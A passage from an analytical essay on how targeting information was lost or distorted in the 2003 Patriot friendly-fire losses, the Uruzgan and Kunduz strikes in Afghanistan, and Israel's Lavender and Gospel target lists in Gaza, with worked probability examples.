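The public accounts leave it unclear whether somebody authorised the launch or let the system fire automatically. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile after deciding to engage, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley attributes both losses to automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board describes the war's operating protocol as "largely automatic". In either case, the crew had seen the track and accepted that they should engage it.

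The two governments also stressed different causes. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause. A working transponder would have prevented the engagement, but some transponders were bound to fail in a campaign of this size.

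### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before anything was fired. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White passed near Karbala in central Iraq while flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

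The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the events on the ground, based on CENTCOM's summary of the investigation. A battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

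The tactical director at the command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

The Washington Post instead reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report on NBC News Clone, quotes the summary as saying that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. If the quotation is accurate, it supports Hawley. A person gave the order that made the launch possible but may never have decided to attack, because under the standby arrangement any battery in automatic mode with a hostile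 track would fire once it was made ready.

Accounts also differ on what the batteries were tracking. CENTCOM concluded that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, but did not explain how. A Texas television station, CBS-11 News (2004), had earlier reported evidence that Patriot radars showed friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. Hawley writes that radar interference had created the track and that no real object was there. In his account, the interceptor, a new type called PAC-3 with its own seeker, was searching for a ballistic missile when it locked on to White's F/A-18.

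Hawley's version carries some weight because he assessed the losses for the Army and knew members of the investigating team, though his essay presents no radar data. If he is right, the battery was not tracking the jet, so even a fully working transponder might not have helped. Neither he nor the Defense Science Board says whether White's transponder answered any query, and the press reports of CENTCOM's summary do not mention it.

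The Tornado battery had only a weak link to other units. In the F/A-18 case, the two batteries and the command post knew of each other's reports, and this spread the error. Suppose, for illustration, that a battery shows a false missile in one of every 1,000 hours. If the errors are independent, two batteries will both show one in the same hour only once in a million hours. If the same interference or software fault affects both, it could happen once in 1,000. A second report is therefore strong evidence only when it comes from a different kind of source. In the published accounts, every report that reached the tactical director came from a Patriot unit.

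White would have been saved if the director had known that a friendly jet, and no missile, was in that airspace. White and his wingman knew a friendly jet was there, as presumably did the controllers routing aircraft back to the carrier. The director heard of a missile from two batteries. Before giving his order, he could have asked which mode the batteries were in. He could still have aborted the interceptors afterwards, but there was hardly any time. White's father said that the interceptors destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son reported seeing them launch.

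An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley regards this criticism as hindsight. CENTCOM told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the director apparently received no reprimand.

### How often a launch was a mistake

According to the Defense Science Board's unclassified summary, coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in 30 days within the radar coverage of about 60 Patriot batteries. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The board's task force judged the missile defence a substantial success.

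Patriot fired at aircraft on two of those 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500, so a crew could easily go through the war without seeing a serious mistake. But there were so few real missiles that mistakes made up a large share of the engagements. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them (18%) at friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 2% to 52%). Even so, the crews had far less reason to trust a missile symbol than the system's record with passing aircraft would suggest.

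Hawley describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, although the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. If his total and the Defense Science Board's count of nine are both right, the Tornado was the only target that Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war. According to the copied NBC report, CENTCOM officials said at least ten Iraqi missiles were shot down, which would barely change the proportion.

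### Trust, and the means to doubt

Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army's trust in the system. He argues that the Army assumed it was reliable and did not prepare crews to supervise it. After 1991 the Army reduced crews' experience and training, and the training came to consist largely of rote drills. The Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. Sources differ somewhat on the competence of the crew that shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence called it fully trained, while a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database called it inexperienced. Both could be true, since Hawley's criticism included the Army's standard for a trained crew.

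Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he recalls a member of the Army's investigation saying that the paper had predicted everything. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), came out two years after the losses, so outsiders cannot easily check the prediction.

Hawley's other explanation is that crews struggle to stay vigilant. In 2004 the general in command at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People do watch poorly for rare events over long periods, but neither crew seems to have missed anything on its screen in 2003. Both saw a track, reacted quickly and misjudged it. The evidence better fits Hawley's related point that operators who have been passively monitoring struggle to regain a grasp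 of the situation.

The competing explanation to excessive trust is that the crews had no information that gave them reason to doubt the machine. Excessive trust did matter, because a more sceptical crew at the Tornado battery, with the same information, might have held fire a little longer, and the software would then probably have corrected itself. But waiting would also have risked the crew's own lives if the missile was real, and that risk was only sensible if they had a reason to think a false alarm likely.

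Such reasons included Mode 4's poor performance in many training exercises, criteria far broader than the Iraqi threat required, and a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Army could have taught crews all of this without a data link before the war, but training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. The crew lacked information both about the particular aircraft and about how often its own equipment went wrong.

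Trust in the system explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because by then commanders distrusted it enough to put its launchers on standby. Their second check failed because it relied on more reports from Patriot units, and because the man in charge of it was not thinking of what his order would do. More scepticism might have led him to ask which mode the system was in, but it would not have given him independent information about the track.

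General scepticism of the system is also risky. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design, and Hawley warns that operators who interfere too much during such an attack could be overwhelmed. *Patriot Wars* therefore recommends that crews learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to check it.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot losses, one of its four cases, to earlier flaws in how the armed forces buy systems and develop software. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that most serious testing comes just before the formal reviews, when it is too late to redesign much. The broad classification criteria and the all-or-nothing automatic mode were in place long before any crew operated the system.

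### Changes after 2003

The quickest change came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers authorised the specific engagement. Hawley points out that an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get this authorisation, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

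The British changes dealt with the silent transponder. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air defence systems, and more control for Patriot operators.

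The Army added oversight of firing decisions and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003, including how to question the system's classification. Hawley considers the most important change to be that the Army now accepts the system can be wrong. But he found that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved on before they were fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. In an undated paper, Behrens, an Army air defence colonel, writes that the services still struggle to make their air defence systems work together.

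Friendly fire also brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks in that year's Iran war. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot down all three. According to the newspaper's sources, Kuwaiti forces had declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If the report is right, no ground battery shot them down, and the case has little to do with Patriot. CENTCOM declined to comment on the report. No official findings appear to have been public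 by early October 2026, so it is not yet possible to say who knew that the jets were American or what the pilot was told.

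## Two strikes in Afghanistan: Uruzgan in 2010 and the Kunduz hospital in 2015

American forces killed civilians in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 and at a hospital in the city of Kunduz on 3 October 2015. In both strikes, people identified the targets themselves, watching video for an hour or more and describing it to one another over text chat and radio, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had acted on a symbol chosen by software. A commander on the ground approved each attack without being able to see the target.

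### The chain in Uruzgan

At 02:45 on 21 February 2010, three helicopters took off carrying a 12-member US Special Forces team, according to the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020). The team and its Afghan partners went to the village of Khod. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were massing to attack them, and before dawn aircrews overhead noticed three vehicles moving through the area.

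Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, on Geographical Imaginations, Gregory describes men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers, mechanics, and families going to medical appointments or visiting relatives. The presence of women and children was the fact most likely to have shown that the convoy was civilian.

A Predator drone filmed the vehicles. Its pilot and camera operator sat at an air base in Nevada with a mission intelligence coordinator, who followed the text chat. Analysts called screeners watched the same video at Hurlburt Field in Florida. HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, describes a team of two screeners under a supervisor. The chief screener was a civilian contractor who outranked the other, a junior Air Force officer. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reports that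 the contractor's role surprised the Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, who asked her what company she worked for.

The screeners in Florida typed what they saw. The coordinator read it to the pilot, the pilot radioed an air controller with the ground force, and the controller told the Army captain in command. An observation therefore went through four handovers before it reached the captain, who authorised the strike and then relied on attack helicopters to carry it out.

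### Children and rifles

The drone crew looked for weapons early on. In the transcript extract in Harper's (2017), the pilot asks "Is that a rifle?" and the camera operator cannot tell. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory recounts a later exchange about passengers in the pick-up who all seemed to have a cold spot on their chests. The pilot said that men wrapped items in their clothes so that nobody could identify the items.

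Under this explanation, the lack of a visible weapon counted as a sign of hostility, which is a mistake in reasoning. If seeing a rifle makes an attack more likely, then looking for one and not finding it must make an attack less likely, at least slightly, even if insurgents often hide their weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera would show a rifle in half of all insurgent convoys and would appear to show one in 5% of civilian convoys. Seeing no rifle then multiplies the odds that the convoy is hostile by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, so a crew that put the chance of hostility at 50% should lower it to about 34%.

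The report of children changed more visibly. The table follows it through the released transcript and McHale's findings.

| Who was speaking | Version of the report |
|---|---|
| Screener in Florida | At least one child near a vehicle |
| Pilot, to the air controller | Two possible children, and a possible rifle |
| Crew, when the controller asked about ages | Adolescents or early teens |
| Pilot, in a later update | One adolescent |
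| Air controller, in reply | A 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous |
| What the captain understood, according to McHale | Only armed insurgents |

The word "possible" came from the crew. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screener had not said "possible child". The pilot also wondered why screeners were so much quicker to report children than rifles. His radio message then used "possible" for both a screener's sighting and the crew's own guess about a rifle, so the controller could not tell that one had better support than the other.

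The change of age is harder to judge. It is difficult to tell a person's age from infrared video taken miles away, and "adolescent" may have been the more accurate word for some of the passengers. But the word also moved them closer to the category in which the crew had already put almost everyone else. Gregory notes that the crew began with words such as "individuals" and "guys" before settling on "MAMs", short for military-age males. Swanson, an anti-war campaigner who reproduces parts of the transcript, quotes equally neutral early radio traffic about "dismounts" and "movers". A military-age male is any man or boy who looks old enough to fight, but on the radio the term sounded like a finding. When the controller replied to the update, he compared the adolescent with an armed fighter, although the update had not mentioned a weapon.

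McHale blamed the drone crew's inaccurate reports for the captain's belief that insurgents were rushing to reinforce the village, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He wrote that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" any information that suggested otherwise. The transcript supports this, but it also shows that the air controller heard more than once about possible children. The transcript covers cockpit conversations and radio traffic, and the controller probably briefed the captain face to face, so some of the information may have been lost on the ground and not in Nevada.

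The captain could have checked what he was told, since the aircrews followed the convoy for more than three hours, during part of which it was driving away from Khod. He could have asked for the screeners' own words, which were written in the chat. He could also have had the helicopter crews take a closer look, though this would have warned the convoy if it was hostile. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that after their first salvo the crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, and stopped firing. An infrared image shows heat but not colour, so a drone filming by night could not have provided this clue.

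According to the Lawrence Journal-World, McHale also found that the command posts that were supposed to support the captain worked badly and never gave him the information that would have shown the vehicles to be harmless. The captain had no other view of the convoy, so the command posts were the only part of the chain with a reason to question the crew's account.

Nobody established an exact death toll. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 killed and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times later reported at least 15 killed. Gregory reports 23 compensation payments. Commanders took almost 12 hours to report civilian casualties, although McHale thought they had ample evidence. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that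 civilians had probably died, despite drone video of women and children at the scene.

### Kunduz: two correct sets of coordinates

Taliban fighters captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people, on 28 September 2015. US Special Forces and Afghan units fought their way back in two nights later and held the police chief's compound against repeated attacks. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a trauma hospital 928 metres south-west of the compound.

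*Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (Hickman, 2016) presents the findings of the US military's inquiry, led by Major General William Hickman. On 29 September, MSF sent the international coalition's headquarters in Kabul a memorandum with the coordinates of its four sites in Kunduz. The United Nations' humanitarian office emailed much the same information to the headquarters' operations centre. Hickman counted at least 35 people in the chain of command who received the hospital's location by email before the strike. The hospital had also been on the no-strike list since October 2014, but one military database called it "Kondoz Hospital (Kondoz) Spinzar", which someone searching for MSF could easily miss. Staff added MSF's other three sites to the list only on 23 October 2015, almost three weeks after the strike.

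The Americans meant to attack a compound of the Afghan intelligence service, then believed to be in Taliban hands. An Afghan unit planned to raid it on the night of 2 October and gave the American ground force commander its coordinates. The intelligence compound lay 506 metres from the police compound, in nearly the same direction as the hospital.

The Americans had accurate coordinates for both the hospital and the intended target. The aircraft's crew never received the hospital's coordinates and came to disregard those for the target.

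### The early take-off

The aircraft was an AC-130U, a large gunship that circles its target and fires from its side. It left 69 minutes early because the aircraft already supporting the ground force had run out of ammunition. The crew missed its briefing and took off without a chart of protected sites.

At 18:47 the air headquarters at Bagram emailed the missing material, including the hospital's location, to an officer in the crew, but he did not receive it before the strike. The aircraft's data link failed at 21:09, after which no email could get through. This failure can hardly be the whole explanation, because the email had been sent more than two hours earlier. Hickman found that the headquarters did not confirm that the email had arrived and did not try to pass the information by radio. An investigator later examined the officer's computer and found that the email's receipt time was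 15:26 on 4 October, the day after the strike.

Hickman also found that no one had consulted the no-strike list when planning the operations in the city. Lawyers at two headquarters reviewed the plans of 29 and 30 September, but the procedure did not require them to check the list. No specific plan covered the night of 2 to 3 October.

### A field and a gate

A threat from the ground forced the gunship into a wider orbit, where its cameras located points less precisely. When the air controller with the ground force radioed the target's coordinates, the crew's camera pointed at an open field, 329 metres west of the intelligence compound. The camera operator searched nearby and found the only large complex he could see, which was the hospital. The fire control officer then changed the stored target location to that complex, "since that's most likely what it is".

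The navigator told the controller that the coordinates led to a field, and asked whether the large complex 300 metres to the south-west was the target. The controller said yes about 15 seconds later. Neither he nor his commander could see either building, and they relied on what Afghan officers told them through an interpreter. The aircrew did not know this. Hickman thought that a reference to what "your sensor is on right now" had led the crew to believe the controller was watching the same picture.

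The crew saw nine people walking about the grounds and could not see any of them carrying anything. The navigator reported nine adult men but did not describe what they were doing. The controller answered that the compound was under Taliban control and that all nine were therefore hostile. That claim would have been doubtful even at the intelligence compound, and here it rested entirely on mistaking the hospital for that compound.

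The best chance to correct the mistake came when the gunship moved to an orbit directly over the city. The camera operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the intelligence compound, which he thought looked like a prison. He told the crew he wanted to be sure they had the right compound before they declared people hostile. The controller said he had great confidence in his coordinates, which were correct. The navigator replied that they had led the crew to an open field, but only the earlier, less accurate reading had done so. He never told the ground force that the coordinates now led to a different large compound.

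The crew asked for a physical description instead. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate, then added that the gate was on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, but the intelligence compound's only vehicle gate was on the south. It is unclear where the wrong detail came from, but an interpreter and at least three other people had handled the description before the crew heard it. One crew member later wrote that it had made them "100%" certain.

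A rough calculation shows how much better the coordinates were than the description. Within a square kilometre of the city, a reading that could be off by 330 metres narrows the location to about a third of the area, which gives about 1.6 bits of information. Asking for a description was reasonable at that stage. If the error falls to within a 10-metre square, the coordinates identify one square among 10,000 and give about 13.3 bits. Knowing which of a compound's four sides has the gate gives 2 bits at most. A wall with several buildings inside it gives almost no information because, as Hickman's team noted, that describes much of any Afghan city. The actual accuracy of the gunship's cameras is secret, so the 10 metres are an assumption, but the coordinates would still give more information than the description if the figure were 50 metres.

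Just before the attack, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building in the middle of the compound. The controller, who could not see the building, confirmed it. In the recorded exchange, the description of the shape came from the crew, who were looking at the hospital. Hickman criticised the navigator's leading questions. The crew treated the controller's answer as independent support for their identification, although he was mostly agreeing with their own description.

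### The approval

The commander later said he authorised the attack because he believed Taliban fire had pinned down the Afghan raiding party near its objective. He had heard gunfire to the west, and an Afghan officer had told him to strike at once. In fact, the raiding party was about 9 kilometres from its objective and was not under fire. The gunship's crew knew where the raiding party was because they had been following its vehicles on camera.

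Hickman rejected lost information as an excuse for the commander. He called the commander's account implausible and found that the commander had wilfully broken the rules of engagement. The commander claimed the authority to defend others, but the controller had talked of "softening" the target for the Afghans, which suggested an attack to prepare for the raid. The attack would have been unauthorised even if the crew had correctly identified the intelligence compound and spared the hospital.

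The aircraft commander, who also had to consent before the crew fired, knew that the raiding party was safe and that nobody in the compound had done anything hostile. One of the crew had complained that the controller was very vague. The crew were in no hurry, since the gunship had recently refuelled and they had already watched the hospital for about an hour. They asked which building to hit and whether they could fire on people too, but never asked what threat the attack was meant to stop.

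### Who could have connected the coordinates

The gunship's crew did not have the hospital's location, and the people who had it did not know where the crew was aiming. The special operations headquarters at Bagram, which was responsible for the ground force, believed that the Afghans intended to raid a prison in the south of the city, and it had a drone watching that prison. The ground force commander acknowledged that he may have received the hospital's coordinates by radio during the earlier fighting, but he never asked the crew for the coordinates of the building it was aiming at.

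The table lists the main occasions on which somebody could have compared the two.

| Local time | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 September | Staff and lawyers review the plans for the city | Nobody checks the no-strike list |
| 2 October, 18:47 | The air headquarters emails the hospital's location to the gunship | The email does not arrive, and nobody follows it up |
| 3 October, between 01:00 and 02:00 | The coordinates lead the camera to the correct building | The navigator does not tell the ground force |
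| 02:07 | A crew member radios the coordinates of the building to the air headquarters | Nobody acknowledges or plots them |
| 02:19 | MSF telephones the special operations headquarters | Staff question the crew but do not order a ceasefire |
| 02:38 | The commander hears that the target is the hospital | He ends the attack |

At 02:07 a member of the gunship's crew radioed the target's coordinates to a headquarters that also had the hospital's coordinates. This was the first time both sets were in one place, but the crew opened fire at 02:08. The crew member had also used the wrong radio procedure, and nothing in the process required the gunship to wait for an answer.

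After MSF called, the special operations headquarters did not immediately realise that the gunship was hitting the trauma centre. Staff there assumed that it was attacking something else nearby, so they asked the crew whether its fire was affecting the trauma centre "to the south". The crew answered that all its rounds were landing in and around the T-shaped building, which was its name for the same place. Hickman writes in one passage that the headquarters realised the mistake at 02:25, and in another that an officer returned to the operations centre with the news at 02:33. The gunship fired 211 rounds in half an hour, and on either timing it kept firing for several minutes after somebody knew what it was hitting.

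### The toll and the dispute over intent

Hickman counted at least 30 dead and about 37 wounded. MSF (2016) reports 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* mentions the higher figure and states that the US government relied mainly on MSF for its estimates and did not verify them independently.

MSF published its own review a month after the attack, based on interviews with employees, satellite images, emails and telephone records. Christopher Stokes, the charity's general director, said that from inside the hospital the attack looked like one made "with a purpose to kill and destroy". He also said MSF did not know what had happened in the cockpit or the chain of command. According to Hickman, MSF thought the attack lasted about an hour, but the aircraft's video shows the crew fired for 30 minutes.

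The crew meant to hit the building and did so repeatedly, but people inside would have experienced the same accurate fire whether or not the crew knew it was a hospital. The recorded conversations are better evidence of intent. Crew members call the hospital a prison complex and argue about which compound is the right one, which would be odd if they knew what the building was. But the military was investigating itself, and much of the released report is blacked out. American intelligence had reported before the strike that insurgents visited the hospital, where MSF openly treated wounded fighters from both sides. Hickman found no evidence that this intelligence reached the aircrew, and no specific report that insurgents used the hospital as a base.

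The hospital's markings are also disputed. Staff had laid two MSF flags on the roof that afternoon, and the building was brightly lit. CENTCOM stresses that there was no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night. Hickman thought such a symbol might have prevented the attack. But markings were only a last safeguard, because the military had had the hospital's coordinates in its own records for a year.

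### Punishment and repair

After the Uruzgan strike, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, disciplined six officers and ordered a review of training. Two of the six, both junior officers, received letters of admonishment. The US Air Force (2010) acknowledged problems with communication, experience and decision-making on the ground and in the air. McChrystal had already brought most special operations troops under his direct control in March 2010, though Stars and Stripes could not establish whether the strike was the reason.

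Better training could have made the crew more careful with words such as "possible" and "adolescent", so it addressed the handover where McHale found the main distortion. But a captain would still have heard the screener's report through a coordinator, a pilot and a controller, and depended on all three. Giving him the typed message, or reading it to him word for word, would have preserved the report even if the crew disbelieved it. The change of command had even less to do with the loss of information, since the misleading account came from an Air Force crew in Nevada.

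After Kunduz, the military identified 16 people for possible discipline, including a general. CENTCOM lists the disciplinary measures as suspensions, one removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a court martial, according to Dawn. General John Campbell, then the commander in Afghanistan, concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. He did not call this a war crime, a label that CENTCOM says is typically reserved for intentional acts.

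The coalition's headquarters changed its planning procedure on 25 October to include the no-strike list, and the special operations command did the same three days later. The rule is sensible, but checking the planned target at Kunduz, the intelligence compound, against the list would not have revealed a problem. The rule would have helped only if the planners had also marked the hospital on a map and the map had reached the crew.

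Campbell also replaced most of Hickman's recommendations with his own, because he considered the originals unrelated to the immediate cause. Three of his address how information was lost. Units were to have a series of backup methods in case a communications system failed, which addresses the undelivered email. Higher headquarters were to follow operations more closely, so that staff with the hospital's coordinates would know what the gunship was doing. Headquarters were also to stop running so many parallel information systems and build a common picture. His recommendations for reviews after every strike on a building and for better risk assessment are more general.

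None of Campbell's recommendations required a crew to send the coordinates of the building it was targeting to someone with the no-strike list and wait for an answer before firing. Such a check would have caught the error whether it came from a wrong description, an inaccurate camera, a misleading answer from the ground or anything else. When troops are under fire, some could die during the delay. At Kunduz, however, the crew had over an hour, and the headquarters needed only to compare two sets of coordinates it already had.

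## Gaza: computer-generated target lists and the World Central Kitchen convoy

At Kunduz, a gunship crew picked the wrong building by sight. In the Gaza war, which began in October 2023, Israeli officers approved some targets from lists that software had compiled. The best-known account of those lists came out on 3 April 2024, two days after Israeli drones killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen (WCK), but the two cases are separate. No published evidence shows that software selected the aid convoy, and the retired general who led the military's inquiry said that officers had identified the supposed Hamas gunmen from drone video alone.

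### What Lavender and Gospel produce

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other sites to target because militants may be using them, and Lavender suggests people to target. Both are decision-support systems, like the US military's Maven Smart System. The Conversation describes a third program, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people Lavender has marked and alerts the Israeli military when they return home, often to their families.

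Little is publicly known about the data Gospel uses. In November 2023, the military described it as a tool that automatically extracts current intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation to compare with their own finding. According to Common Dreams, it identifies dozens of buildings and structures as targets in a single day.

More is known about Lavender, nearly all of it from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *Lavender*. On their account, the program draws on mass surveillance of Gaza's population. Its developers gave it the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searches for people with similar records. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, suggests clues that such a program could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant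 or changing phones every few months. Lavender gives each person a score from 1 to 100, and commanders decide the minimum score for putting someone on the list. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

One officer objected that the training examples included civil defence workers. If he is right, some of the program's errors began in its training data. A program trained on rescue workers labelled as militants will mark similar people as militants, and a check that uses the same labels will count those results as correct.

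### Twenty seconds and ten per cent

The officer at the end of this process received a name. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One of the six said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. According to the same passage, the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

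Checking that a target is male catches few mistakes if most of the people wrongly marked are men. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 names on a list are wrong, and 10 of those 100 are women. Removing those 10 leaves 90 errors among 990 names, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

The army could have checked at least some targets for longer. Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working eight-hour days could finish in 39 days. A ten-minute check would be too slow for a man about to fire a rocket, but many people on the list were low-ranking suspects whom the army planned to attack at home.

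The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the IDF says that the data are only advisory and that people make the key decisions. The IDF also said that it did not use artificial intelligence to predict whether a person was a terrorist, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the IDF did not deny that Lavender existed.

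The testimony and the denial conflict less than they seem to. A database that cross-references sources can also rank people, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name still makes the decision. The dispute is about whether officers looked at the evidence before deciding. Time-stamped records of approvals would help to settle it, but neither side has published any. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets reported the figures within days, but they mostly repeated what the same six officers had said. Their coverage therefore adds little independent confirmation, as with the second Patriot battery's report in 2003.

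The two figures also differ in reliability. The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of his own habit, and other teams may have taken longer. The 10% came from a manual check of several hundred names. With 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 7% and 14%, but this uncertainty matters less than how the checkers defined a militant. If 10% held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and because a bomb dropped on a home can kill relatives who were not on it.

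### What a score leaves out

A single score can preserve all the information in a file about whether a man is a fighter. If a program calculated the exact probability from all the evidence in the file, nobody could make a better guess by reading it. In the notation used earlier, with the file as Y and the score as Z, I(X;Z) would equal I(X;Y). Real programs fall short of this, but even a perfect score would leave two problems.

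Some information is lost when a person's score is reduced to a name on a list. In an invented example, a list of 1,000 people has an overall error rate of 10%, and the program's probabilities are accurate.

| Probability of being a fighter | People on the list | Wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 10 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 |

If the scores were visible, an officer with time to read 200 files would choose the bottom group, which includes 60 of the 100 mistakes. A list of names alone doesn't show where checking is most useful, so the officer would have to choose at random, and the 200 files would include about 20 mistakes.

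The other problem is that a score does not show which evidence it is based on. Suppose an officer knows that a suspect gave his phone to a cousin in September. If most of the score came from the phone's contacts, the suspect should probably come off the list. If it came from recordings of him giving orders, the phone hardly matters, but his score is 90 in both cases. The best reason to have an officer approve the target is that the officer may know something that is not in the file, and the officer cannot use that knowledge properly without seeing the evidence.

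When Lavender marked the wrong person, the surveillance files may well have contained information that would have cleared him. That information was lost when the program turned the files into a score and the score became a name. The approving officer could apparently have asked for the raw material but was not required to.

### Thresholds set by commanders

Later testimony places more emphasis on commanders' choices. In October 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published interviews with four military intelligence soldiers. One, identified as A, said that the army had known almost nothing about Hamas's forces at field level and had started nearly from scratch. Anews' *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings* (2026) reports his statement that the army quickly loosened its criteria for a target.

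People did some of the careless marking he described. In Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, A recalls reservists with no intelligence background looking for "the small fry", and says that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target. An analyst who works this way loses as much evidence as any program does. Haaretz attributed the number of civilian deaths to a policy of using as much firepower as possible, not simply to mistaken identification.

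This fits the account in +972 Magazine better than it first appears to. One of the officers Abraham interviewed said that the number of targets depended on where commanders set the threshold, and that a broad definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff. With a low threshold, even a perfectly accurate program would have produced a long list of minor figures. The software made it possible to compile such a list quickly.

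In one strike described in the new testimony, planners had identified the target correctly. On 31 October 2023, aircraft bombed inhabited buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander. A soldier identified as D said that planners knew Biari was underground but not which building he was under, so they decided to destroy all the buildings above his tunnel. According to A, intelligence estimates of the possible civilian harm ran to 250 or 300 people, so the decision went to the chief of staff, the head of the armed forces. The IDF replied that it had not expected hundreds of casualties and that the damage exceeded its assessment. If the soldiers are right, the chief of staff knew the likely civilian harm and accepted it, and better information would not have changed his decision. On the IDF's account, he approved the attack using an estimate that was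 far too low.

### The convoy's agreed route

On 1 April 2024, World Central Kitchen was moving food from a jetty on Gaza's coast to its warehouse in Deir al-Balah. Israeli strikes on the convoy that night killed an Australian citizen, and Australia appointed Mark Binskin, a former chief of its air force, to examine Israel's response. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade published his findings in the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). Binskin could not compel anyone to talk to him, but the IDF let him watch 90 minutes of unedited drone video, without sound.

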